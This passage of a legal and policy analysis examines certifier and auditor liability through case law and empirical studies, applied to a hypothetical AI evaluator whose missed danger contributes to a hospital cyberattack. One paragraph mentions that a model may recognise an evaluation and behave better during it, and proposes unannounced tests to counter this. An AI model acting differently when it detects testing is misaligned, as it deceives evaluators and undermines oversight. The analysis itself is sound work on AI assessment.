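Zayda Hanberry bought a pair of shoes that carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping* magazine, which told readers it had satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good. She slipped in them on her kitchen floor and was badly hurt. She claimed that the shoes were dangerously slippery on vinyl, and that the magazine had either not tested them or tested them carelessly.

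In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let Hanberry sue a magazine publisher for negligent misrepresentation over shoes the magazine had endorsed. The publisher had not made or sold the shoes, but it had used its reputation to help sell them and profited from doing so. The judges refused to make it strictly liable. They also stressed that Hanberry was complaining about the shoe's general design, since a magazine that approves a sample can't be expected to know about a fault in one particular pair.

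#### A standards body that played down AIDS

William Snyder caught HIV from a blood transfusion during heart surgery in August 1984, before a direct test for the virus was available. Some experts had wanted blood banks to use a hepatitis test instead, because many people at risk of AIDS had also had hepatitis. The American Association of Blood Banks, which set standards for its members and inspected them, advised against this and publicly described the risk from transfusions as very small.

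In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's supreme court upheld a jury's verdict that the association was negligent and 30% responsible, which made its share of the damages $405,000. Snyder had no contract with the association and had not personally relied on it. But the association had encouraged blood banks and the public to trust its standards, and nearly all blood banks followed them. The court also denied the association the immunity a government agency might have had.

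A California appeal court reached the opposite result in 1999, in a case about a child who was also infected in 1984. It held that the association had owed the child no duty of care, partly because scientists still disagreed that year about what blood banks should do. *Snyder* shows that an assessor can be liable for playing down a risk, but other states may not follow it. It also resembles the L'Aquila prosecution, but an important difference is that the association had published its advice, whereas the Italian scientists had spoken in a meeting.

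#### A home-built aircraft

An amateur built a light aircraft from a kit and fitted a gearbox that did not suit the propeller. An inspector from the Popular Flying Association approved the work, and the association certified that the plane was fit to fly. The plane crashed on a test flight and injured a passenger, Perrett.

England's Court of Appeal held in *Perrett v. Collins* (1998) that both the inspector and the association owed the passenger, Perrett, a duty of care. The plane could not lawfully fly without the certificate, and the inspection was meant to protect the people on board. It did not matter whether Perrett had known about the certificate, since passengers cannot check a plane's gearbox themselves before flying.

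#### A ship that should have stayed in port

The *Nicholas H* was carrying metal from South America to Europe when a crack appeared in its hull. It anchored off Puerto Rico, where a surveyor called for permanent repairs. He worked for a classification society, a private body that sets standards for ships and checks whether they meet them. The owners did not want to pay for a dry dock. The surveyor changed his mind and let the ship sail with temporary repairs, and it sank within days.

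The lost cargo was worth about $6 million. The law limited the shipowners' liability, and the cargo owners recovered only $500,000 from them, so they sued the society for the rest. In *Marc Rich v. Bishop Rock* (1995), the House of Lords ruled by four to one that the society owed them no duty, even if the surveyor had been careless.

The claimants had lost their own cargo, so this was not pure economic loss, and the judges gave other reasons for rejecting the claim. International rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, and both sides bought insurance on that basis. A claim against the society would have let cargo owners get round the limit on shipowners' liability and added another layer of insurance, raising the price of shipping. The judges also feared that societies would become reluctant to survey damaged ships, which most need surveying.

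### What separates the cases

| Case | Harm | Was the assessor's approval needed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hanberry* | Injury | No | Claim could go ahead |
| *Snyder* | HIV infection | No, but nearly all blood banks followed the standards | Liable for 30% |
| *Perrett* | Injury | Yes, by law | Duty owed |
| PIP in France | Injury and anxiety | Yes, by law | At fault |
| PIP in Germany | Injury | Yes, by law | Duty possible, but no fault found |
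| *Marc Rich* | Lost cargo | In practice, yes | No duty |

Bodily injury widens a certifier's duty. In *Snyder*, *Perrett* and the French cases, people won although they had never dealt with the certifier or relied on what it said. Cardozo's concern about unlimited liability applies less here because only people whom a product physically harms can claim, though there may still be thousands of them, as there were in the claims against TÜV.

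An injury alone does not make an assessor liable. In each successful case, the assessor had some real influence over whether people were exposed to the danger, through a legal requirement, an industry's habits or an advertisement. *Hanberry* is the only case in which the victim's own trust mattered, and the one in which the assessor had the least power over the product.

*Marc Rich* reached the opposite result because the victims were businesses that could spread the loss through contracts and insurance. A drowned sailor's family would have had a much better claim, since the rules that divide the risk of lost cargo were not written for them. The distinction seems right because insurance can replace a cargo owner's metal but not a person.

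### The Brumadinho dam

The deadliest recent disaster to involve a certifier happened near Brumadinho, Brazil, on 25 January 2019, when a dam holding back waste from an iron mine collapsed and the mud killed 270 people. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. In 2018 the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German company separate from TÜV Rheinland, had certified that the dam was stable.

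Prosecutors say TÜV SÜD's engineers certified Vale's dam after calculating a safety factor of 1.09, so the case does not depend on a hidden fraud. The safety factor is the ratio of a dam's strength to the load on it, and a dam is expected to fail when this ratio falls to 1. Prosecutors say the engineers should have required at least 1.3, a margin of 30% rather than 9%. They also allege that Vale had replaced another engineering firm that was unwilling to certify the dam.

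In January 2020 state prosecutors charged 11 people from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD with homicide, and both companies with environmental crimes. Unlike the L'Aquila prosecutors, who alleged negligence, they alleged that the accused knew the dam might collapse and accepted the risk. The case later moved to the federal courts, which accepted new charges in January 2023. A federal court scheduled hearings from February 2026 to May 2027, so on that schedule a verdict cannot come before the middle of 2027.

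Bereaved families and the municipality of Brumadinho have also sued TÜV SÜD's parent company in Munich. The court held its first hearing in September 2021 and had not ruled by the end of 2025. TÜV SÜD says that its subsidiary followed the law and that Vale was responsible for the dam. The families must also show that a German parent company is liable for a certificate its Brazilian subsidiary signed.

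If the prosecutors are right about the calculation, the case barely depends on the duty to follow up warning signs. TÜV Rheinland missed a clue in someone else's records, whereas TÜV SÜD's engineers would have had the unfavourable result in their own. The business they might have lost by refusing to sign would be evidence of a motive, and a court would not need hindsight to see the problem with signing.

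### The patient's family

The family of the patient who died in the hospital attack would have a stronger claim against the example evaluator than the investors would, because the patient suffered physical harm and the family's claim would not depend on the patient having read the report.

In most American states the family would turn to section 324A. The evaluator provided a service to the developer, and tests for attacks on hospitals are plainly meant to protect patients. The family would then need one of the three routes:

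- **Increased risk.** This would work if the developer had removed a safeguard because of the report. It would probably fail if the evaluator had only overlooked a danger that was already there.
- **A duty taken over.** This would work if the developer had stopped its own tests for attacks on hospitals and left them to the evaluator. It would probably fail if the evaluator was only a second check.
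- **Reliance.** This would work if the developer released the model because of the report, or if the hospital gave up a precaution because of it.

The attackers' crime would not automatically protect the evaluator from liability. American courts can hold a careless party liable for a criminal's act if the danger of that act was the reason the party had to take care. English courts are more reluctant to hold one person liable for failing to stop another's crime, so *Perrett* would help an English family less than it first appears to, because nobody had sabotaged the aircraft in that case.

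French law may suit the family best. They would have to prove fault, harm and a causal link between them, but would not have to prove separately that the evaluator owed the patient a duty of care.

The hospitals' damaged equipment is an intermediate case between the patient's death and the investors' losses. Section 324A covers property damage as well as injury. In England, the evaluator could cite *Marc Rich* and argue that hospitals can insure their computers and negotiate with their suppliers.

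#### A warning sign in the developer's records

Suppose the developer told the evaluator that it screened every request to the model for signs of a cyberattack. It also gave the evaluator its computing bills, which showed that traffic had tripled over three months while spending on screening had fallen to zero. The evaluator looked through the bills but did not compare the figures.

Under the French rulings, the evaluator would probably be at fault. It had no general duty to audit the bills, but it had them, and they contradicted what the developer said. It should have sent some harmful requests from an ordinary customer's account, without telling the developer when, to see whether anything stopped them.

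A model may recognise an evaluation and behave better during it. An unannounced test would also help with this, because requests that look like ordinary traffic are harder to recognise as a test. TÜV never had this problem with the implants themselves, but PIP's staff did something similar when they put out the approved gel for expected visitors.

### An evaluator that cannot stop a release

The evaluator's best defense against the family's claim is that it did not decide whether to release the model. TÜV had the power to suspend PIP's certificate, and did so in March 2010, and the inspector in *Perrett* could have kept the plane on the ground. Langenbucher notes that gatekeepers are especially effective when the law requires a company to get their approval. Most AI developers need no such approval and could have released the model whatever the evaluator reported.

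Lack of control is too broad a reason for owing the patient no duty at all, because it would also have excused *Good Housekeeping* and the blood banks' association. *Good Housekeeping* could not stop anyone from selling shoes, and the association could not force a hospital to follow its advice, but courts held that both had to use their influence carefully. Section 324A does not require control either. A developer that relies on a report has let the evaluator affect its decision, even though it could have ignored the report.

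The argument is much stronger on causation. The family must show that the patient would probably have lived if the evaluator had done its work properly, so a court would have to decide what the developer would have done with an accurate report. The developer might have delayed the release, fixed the safeguards, or released the model on the same day anyway.

Documents could often show whether the developer would have acted on a warning. It may have written in its safety framework that it will not release a model that gives material help to attackers. A court could also look at how it responded to earlier warnings. If outside evaluators had reported serious dangers ten times before and the developer had delayed or changed the model eight times, a court could reasonably find that it would probably have done so again. If it had released the model unchanged eight times, the family would probably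 lose on this point.

An accurate report could also have saved the patient even if the developer had done nothing. An evaluator with the right to publish could have warned hospitals, which might then have disconnected their critical systems. The family would need evidence that this hospital read such warnings and acted on them. An evaluator that could report only to the developer would have a better defence, because it could not have warned the hospital.

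Laws that require outside assessment would weaken the argument further. If a developer could not release a model without an evaluator's approval, the evaluator would be in the same position as the inspector in *Perrett*. A law that requires only an annual audit, like the one in Illinois, gives evaluators less power, since a developer can release a model between audits. But if an auditor found a serious danger and left it out of the report, it could hardly defend itself against a claim by a victim's family by arguing that nobody would have heeded a warning.

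## Does liability improve assessments, and can assessors pay

Most of the evidence on whether liability improves assessments comes from studies of auditors, because courts and legislatures have changed auditors' liability many times. Researchers can compare audits before and after a change, or between places that changed the law and places that did not, but it is hard to tell better assessments from more cautious ones.

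### Auditors after a change in the law

Auditors must warn readers if they seriously doubt that a company can stay in business for another year. This "going-concern" warning is the closest thing in auditing to a forecast, and anyone can check later whether the company went bankrupt.

California's *Bily* ruling in 1992 and a 1995 New Jersey law made it harder for outsiders to sue careless auditors. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans, 2016) used these changes as a natural experiment and found that auditors then gave fewer going-concern warnings to companies in those states, compared with companies elsewhere. It also found that auditors were more likely to warn about struggling clients in states with stricter liability.

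In 1995 Congress made it harder for investors to bring class actions against auditors and limited an auditor's damages to its own share of the blame. Geiger and a colleague examined the last audit reports of 383 public companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1991 and 1998 (Geiger 2001, *The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation*). Auditors warned of possible failure less often after the Act, even after accounting for differences in the companies' size and financial stress. Because every company in the sample filed for bankruptcy, each report without a warning missed a bankruptcy, though the auditor was not necessarily careless.

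But the Act applied to the whole country, so there was no comparison group. *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets* (Lennox and Li, 2012) adds that all the major American audit firms changed their legal form at about the same time, so researchers can hardly separate the effect of that change from the effect of the Act.

#### More warnings or better ones

A sample of bankrupt companies also can't show how many false alarms auditors raised. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 struggling companies will go bankrupt. Auditors warn about 200 companies, and 50 of those fail. Fear of lawsuits then leads them to warn about 260, and 56 of those fail. Auditors now issue 30% more warnings, but only six of the 60 extra warnings are about companies that fail. The other 54 alarm the lenders of companies that survive.

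*There's No Place Like Home* found that auditors outside the four largest firms gave more first-time warnings if such warnings had been common in their state the year before. This produced more false alarms without reducing the number of missed bankruptcies. The study was not about liability, but it suggests that more warnings do not necessarily mean better assessments.

Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, are a more direct sign of error. Hyun Jong Park and colleagues studied restatements from 2000 to 2015, as states adopted or rejected a rule that limits when auditors can blame a client's negligence in lawsuits by outsiders. *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality* (2025), the Translational Research Center's summary of the study, reports that restatements did not change significantly when a state adopted the rule,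 which exposed auditors to more liability. Restatements became less common when a state rejected the rule, which moved liability to clients. Clients also paid higher audit fees, which suggests they wanted more thorough audits.

The lack of a significant change doesn't prove that auditors' liability has no effect, and restatements include only errors that someone finds. But if AI developers behave like these clients, making the developer liable could improve evaluations more than making the evaluator liable, because the developer would then want to pay for better work.

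#### Britain and China

A partner in a British audit firm could once lose personal assets, such as a house, because of a colleague's careless audit. Since 2001, firms have been able to become limited liability partnerships, which protect the personal assets of partners who were not involved. Lennox and Li compared 38 firms that switched with others that did not. They found no significant change in three measures of audit quality, and the fees and client numbers of the firms that switched did not fall.

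Partners in the new firms had less reason to check each other's work, but whoever did a bad audit bore more of the risk, so the two effects may have cancelled out. Because the firm's assets and the careless partner's personal assets were still at stake, the study can't show what would happen if auditors had no liability at all.

From 2010, China required audit firms to adopt a legal form that removed the cap on a negligent auditor's liability. *Legal liability, government intervention and auditor behavior* found that auditors then gave more going-concern warnings, gave clients less room to manipulate profits, and charged higher fees. *Joint and several liability, litigation preconditions and audit quality* found that auditors became more cautious and clients' accounts improved after a court held BDO China jointly liable with other defendants. The effect was stronger where investors could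 sue before a regulator or criminal court had acted.

The Chinese results offer some support for liability, because the number of warnings rose and clients' accounts also seem to have improved. However, the 2010 reform applied to every firm, so other changes in those years may explain part of the result.

#### When a new law changes little

A change in the law doesn't always change an auditor's chance of having to pay. *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability* (Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan, 2020) covers American shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2016. Over that period, shareholders sued auditors less often, and courts dismissed more of the cases. Lawsuits became less likely even after a company had cut its reported income by 10% or more, so better audits can't be the whole explanation.

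The researchers found strong evidence that a 2011 Supreme Court ruling, which narrowed who could be liable for a false statement, reduced what auditors paid. A 2007 ruling on how much shareholders must allege at the start of a case had little clear effect. A study may therefore find no response to a new law because the law made little difference to anyone's risk.

### Credit ratings after Dodd-Frank

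The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 exposed credit rating agencies to more lawsuits and stronger regulation. In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) asked whether ratings then became more accurate or merely lower. They compared 18,606 ratings of American corporate bonds from before the Act with 8,019 from the two years after it.

They counted a false warning whenever an agency gave a bond a speculative grade (BB+ or lower) and the borrower did not default within a year. The share of false warnings fell from 45% to 39%, but companies had become healthier as the economy recovered. When they adjusted for this, the odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high after the Act, and the probability was about 14 percentage points higher.

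Investors also seemed to learn less from the agencies. Before the Act, a bond's price fell by an average of 1.02% when an agency downgraded it. After the Act, it fell by 0.65%. Share prices reacted about half as much as before. The response to bond upgrades did not change.

These results suggest that the agencies became more cautious without becoming more informative, but there are good reasons not to generalise from them:

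- No bond in the sample defaulted within a year of receiving an investment-grade rating, before or after the Act. The agencies had made no such misses for the law to prevent, so the study could detect the cost of extra caution but not its main benefit.
- A BB rating doesn't predict a default within a year, so many "false warnings" were reasonable ratings. The researchers got similar results when they allowed two years and counted only lower grades.
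- The sample left out the complex mortgage products whose ratings had failed so badly in the financial crisis.
- The Act applied to every agency, so the researchers had no untouched group to compare.

Moody's and S&P probably had more reputation to protect in industries where their smaller rival Fitch rated few companies. In those industries the odds of a false warning rose about eightfold, compared with 1.35 times elsewhere. A general change in the economy would not easily explain that difference.

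It is less clear that lawsuits were responsible. Langenbucher notes that the Act's easier rules for starting a fraud claim had limited effect in practice. The Act also gave the SEC more power to punish agencies, and Dimitrov and colleagues couldn't separate the agencies' fear of being sued by investors from their fear of the SEC.

The companies that receive cautious ratings bear much of the burden. Arthur and Rabarison found that low-rated companies borrowed and invested significantly less after the Dodd-Frank Act than similar companies without ratings (*Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, 2021).

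### Changing who chooses and checks the auditor

The best evidence on how to make assessors more honest comes from a randomised experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India that requires many heavily polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor. Before the experiment, a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

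Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. The study covered 473 factories. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover an average audit.
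- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the factory and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Auditors under the old system reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

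Under the new system, false readings of this kind became about 80% less common. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories responded by reducing their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

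#### Lawsuits or supervision

Nobody in Gujarat gained a new right to sue. The regulator could already ban auditors for filing false reports, but this power did little good because hardly anyone checked the reports. Lawsuits have a similar weakness, since a person with lung disease would struggle to trace it to one auditor's false reading. An engineer could expose that reading a few days later.

The experiment is therefore strong evidence that supervision can work, but not that it works better than lawsuits, because it had no comparison group of auditors who faced more liability. It also can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support each other. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would keep winning business despite occasional checks.

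AI evaluations would be harder to check. An engineer can check a smoke reading by measuring the same chimney again, but nobody can directly measure the chance that criminals will use a model to attack a hospital. A repeat audit of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose could still catch invented results or a false figure for the developer's safeguards. Repeating one in five assessments at $500,000 each would add $100,000 to the average cost of an assessment.

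### Over-warning after the L'Aquila verdict

On 31 January 2013, three months after Judge Billi convicted the seven men in L'Aquila, Italian authorities warned of a possible strong earthquake in Garfagnana, a mountain district in Tuscany, after a week of small tremors there. The Civil Protection Department warned the mayor of Castelnuovo di Garfagnana at 9 p.m. He told residents on Twitter to sleep away from home, then decided to evacuate the historic centre. Officials also emptied hospitals and care homes (BBC, *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?*, reprinted with a timeline by barganews, 2013).

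There was no earthquake that night, and everyone went home the next day. The department stressed that the mayors had made the decision to evacuate. Its head, Franco Gabrielli, called the alarm "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence". His spokeswoman said that scientists who thought a risk was between zero and 40% would now report it as 40%. In USB's *Protezione civile in Garfagnana* (2013), a firefighters' union similarly complained that officials had taken people out of their homes for fear of the court's judgment.

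This is plausible, because the scientists, the department and the mayors each had a reason to pass the warning on, and anyone who stopped it would have been blamed for any disaster that followed. But Gabrielli was not a neutral witness, since one of the convicted men had been his department's deputy head. Blitz Quotidiano (2013) also reports that the same thing happened in Garfagnana on 23 January 1985, when residents left their homes after a television alert, no earthquake came, and people accused the authorities of raising a false alarm. Italian officials had therefore issued such a warning long before the L'Aquila trial.

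The warning may have been reasonable even though no major earthquake followed that night. A better test would be to compare how often officials issued alerts after similar tremors across Italy before and after October 2012.

#### Whether false alarms cost lives

Tornado warnings provide better data, because the US National Weather Service issues thousands of them and most are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After adjusting for other differences between the tornadoes and the areas they hit, they found 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries in places where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher.

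People who have sheltered for nothing several times may ignore the next warning, which would explain the result. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe individual behavior, and places with many false alarms may differ in unmeasured ways, such as building quality. They also found that earlier warnings reduced deaths by about as much as false alarms increased them. The Weather Service therefore could not reduce casualties simply by issuing fewer warnings.

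Hospitals that had disconnected their systems for several harmless models might likewise leave them connected when a dangerous one arrived.

#### Whether experts withdraw

The physicist Luciano Maiani, who chaired Italy's national commission on major risks, resigned in protest the day after the verdict, and other members resigned too. However, the country's geophysics institute was still giving advice in January 2013, when its warning led to the alert in Garfagnana. The resignations are evidence that experts were angry and afraid, but not that Italy was short of advisers for long.

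The evidence is stronger that liability affects which clients an assessor accepts. Lennox and Li found that British audit firms took on a riskier mix of public companies after their partners gained limited liability. Some partners had apparently been avoiding those companies for fear of losing their personal savings. This supports Brundage and colleagues' worry that auditors will turn down the riskiest AI systems.

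Assessors can also stay in the market but say less. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology, describes a comment from someone who thought that if auditors could be liable for false assurance, AI audits should stick as closely as possible to yes-or-no questions. An auditor can safely confirm that a developer keeps records of every attack on its systems. Judging whether the model is safe enough to release is much more useful but also much riskier for the auditor.

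### Limits on what an assessor owes

Even a careful court can't collect more money from an assessor than the assessor has. Lennox and Li cite a 2006 estimate that an award of €200 million to €400 million could destroy the British arm of one of the four largest audit firms, and that €30 million to €40 million could close a smaller firm. In the United States, lawsuits bankrupted Laventhol & Horwath, then the seventh-largest audit firm, in 1990. When an audit firm fails, its other clients lose their auditor, and the people suing it share whatever money is left.

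Some countries therefore limit auditors' liability. Section 323 of Germany's Commercial Code limits what an auditor owes for each audit. When Wirecard collapsed in 2020, €1.9 billion that it had reported as cash turned out not to exist. The limit for a negligent audit of a listed company was €4 million, about 0.2% of the missing money. Germany raised the limits in 2021:

| Company audited | Any negligence, before 2021 | Ordinary negligence, now | Gross negligence, now |
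|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company | €4 million | €16 million | No limit |
| Unlisted bank or insurer | €1 million | €4 million | €32 million |
| Other company | €1 million | €1.5 million | €12 million |

Liability for intentional wrongdoing has no limit. The new rules give a large firm a stronger reason to avoid gross negligence, but still protect it from ruin over an ordinary mistake. They would make little difference to a small evaluator that would go bankrupt long before paying €16 million.

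The Companies Act 2006 lets each British company negotiate a limit on its auditor's liability. Shareholders must approve the agreement, which can cover only one year's audit. If the limit is less than a fair and reasonable amount, the law raises it to that amount, so the auditor can't be sure how much it might owe until a court decides.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance it can get (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). The cap helps victims get paid quickly, but a serious accident could do far more damage than it covers.

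### What professional indemnity insurance covers

Professional indemnity insurance, which Americans often call errors and omissions insurance, pays for legal defence and damages when a client or outsider accuses a professional of careless work. It usually covers claims made during the policy year, even if the mistake happened earlier. An evaluator that closes after a disaster and stops paying premiums may therefore have no cover when it is sued, unless it buys "run-off" insurance.

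Policies commonly exclude deliberate fraud, fines, and problems that the professional knew about but did not tell the insurer. Many also exclude promises that go beyond reasonable care, so an evaluator that guaranteed a model's safety might have to pay claims on that guarantee from its own funds. Because of the fraud exclusion, victims may recover more by proving that an evaluator was careless than by proving that it lied.

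An assessor can carry two kinds of insurance and still not be covered for injuries. Many American professional policies exclude bodily injury, which businesses usually insure through a general liability policy, but general liability policies often exclude harm caused by professional advice. The family of the patient in the hospital attack could win its case against the example evaluator and find that neither policy pays.

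#### Cover for AI evaluators

No standard insurance policy for AI evaluators appears to exist, and evaluators rarely publish the terms of their coverage. An evaluator in 2026 would probably start with a professional liability policy that insurers sell to consultants and technology companies, and negotiate the wording.

Insurance exclusions matter more than they used to. Since January 2026, new standard wording has let American insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader AI exclusion that can also apply to professional liability policies. Such an exclusion could leave an evaluator that only tests AI with almost no useful cover.

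Specialist insurers such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company have begun to sell AI policies, mainly for businesses that build or use AI and want protection if it fails. An evaluator needs protection against a different risk, that of missing a danger in someone else's model.

Insurers also have little history to base prices on. Insurers of British auditors had a similar problem in the 1990s. Open claims against the six largest firms rose from 3 in 1983 to 627 in 1993, and Lennox and Li report that cover became harder to get because insurers could no longer predict future claims from past ones.

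### The example evaluator's $10 million

Suppose a court finds that the example evaluator was careless and orders it to pay the hospitals for their full $300 million loss. The evaluator has $10 million of insurance with no relevant exclusion, and $2 million of its own money. The hospitals could recover at most $12 million, or 4% of their loss.

The hospitals would probably get less, because in many American policies defence costs reduce the amount available for damages. If the evaluator's lawyers cost $3 million, the hospitals would share $9 million, or 3% of their loss, before paying their own lawyers. If the patient's family had already settled for $5 million from the same policy, only $4 million would remain.

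A larger evaluator such as METR could not cover the hospitals' loss either. Its $71 million in funding commitments would pay for less than a quarter of the loss, even if METR could use all of it for damages.

#### How much the threat deters

The evaluator can lose only its own $2 million. The insurer pays the first $10 million, and nobody pays the other $288 million. The extra check discussed earlier costs $200,000 and cuts the chance of a miss by three percentage points, which would save the evaluator only $60,000 on average (0.03 × $2 million). The evaluator therefore has no financial reason to run it.

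The insurer has a better reason, because the check would save it $300,000 on average. It could require the check before selling the policy, or offer a discount for it. But the evaluator and insurer together would save at most $360,000, while the check would prevent $9 million of expected harm. Neither would gain from an equally effective check that cost $1 million, although it would be an excellent investment for society.

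If only one miss in ten led to a successful claim, the evaluator and insurer would save $36,000 between them, and neither would want to pay for the $200,000 check. Weil's proposal to require developers to carry the insurance would help, because a developer's insurer could have far more to lose.

#### A cap based on the fee

If the evaluator's liability is capped at a multiple of its $500,000 fee, the hospitals lose less than it first appears, because they could never collect most of the $300 million anyway. The table leaves out legal costs and counts every miss as a successful claim.

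| Cap | Most the hospitals could recover | Share of their loss | Average saving from the check, evaluator and insurer together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fee | $500,000 | 0.2% | $15,000 |
| 10 times the fee | $5 million | 1.7% | $150,000 |
| 20 times the fee | $10 million | 3.3% | $300,000 |
| No cap | $12 million | 4% | $360,000 |

A cap of ten times the fee, the usual example in Coffee's proposal, is too low here. It would cost the hospitals $7 million compared with having no cap, and even the insurer would have no reason to want the check. A cap of 20 times the fee would cost the hospitals only $2 million, and the insurer would still want the check. Because this cap matches the insurance, the evaluator could pay the award and stay in business.
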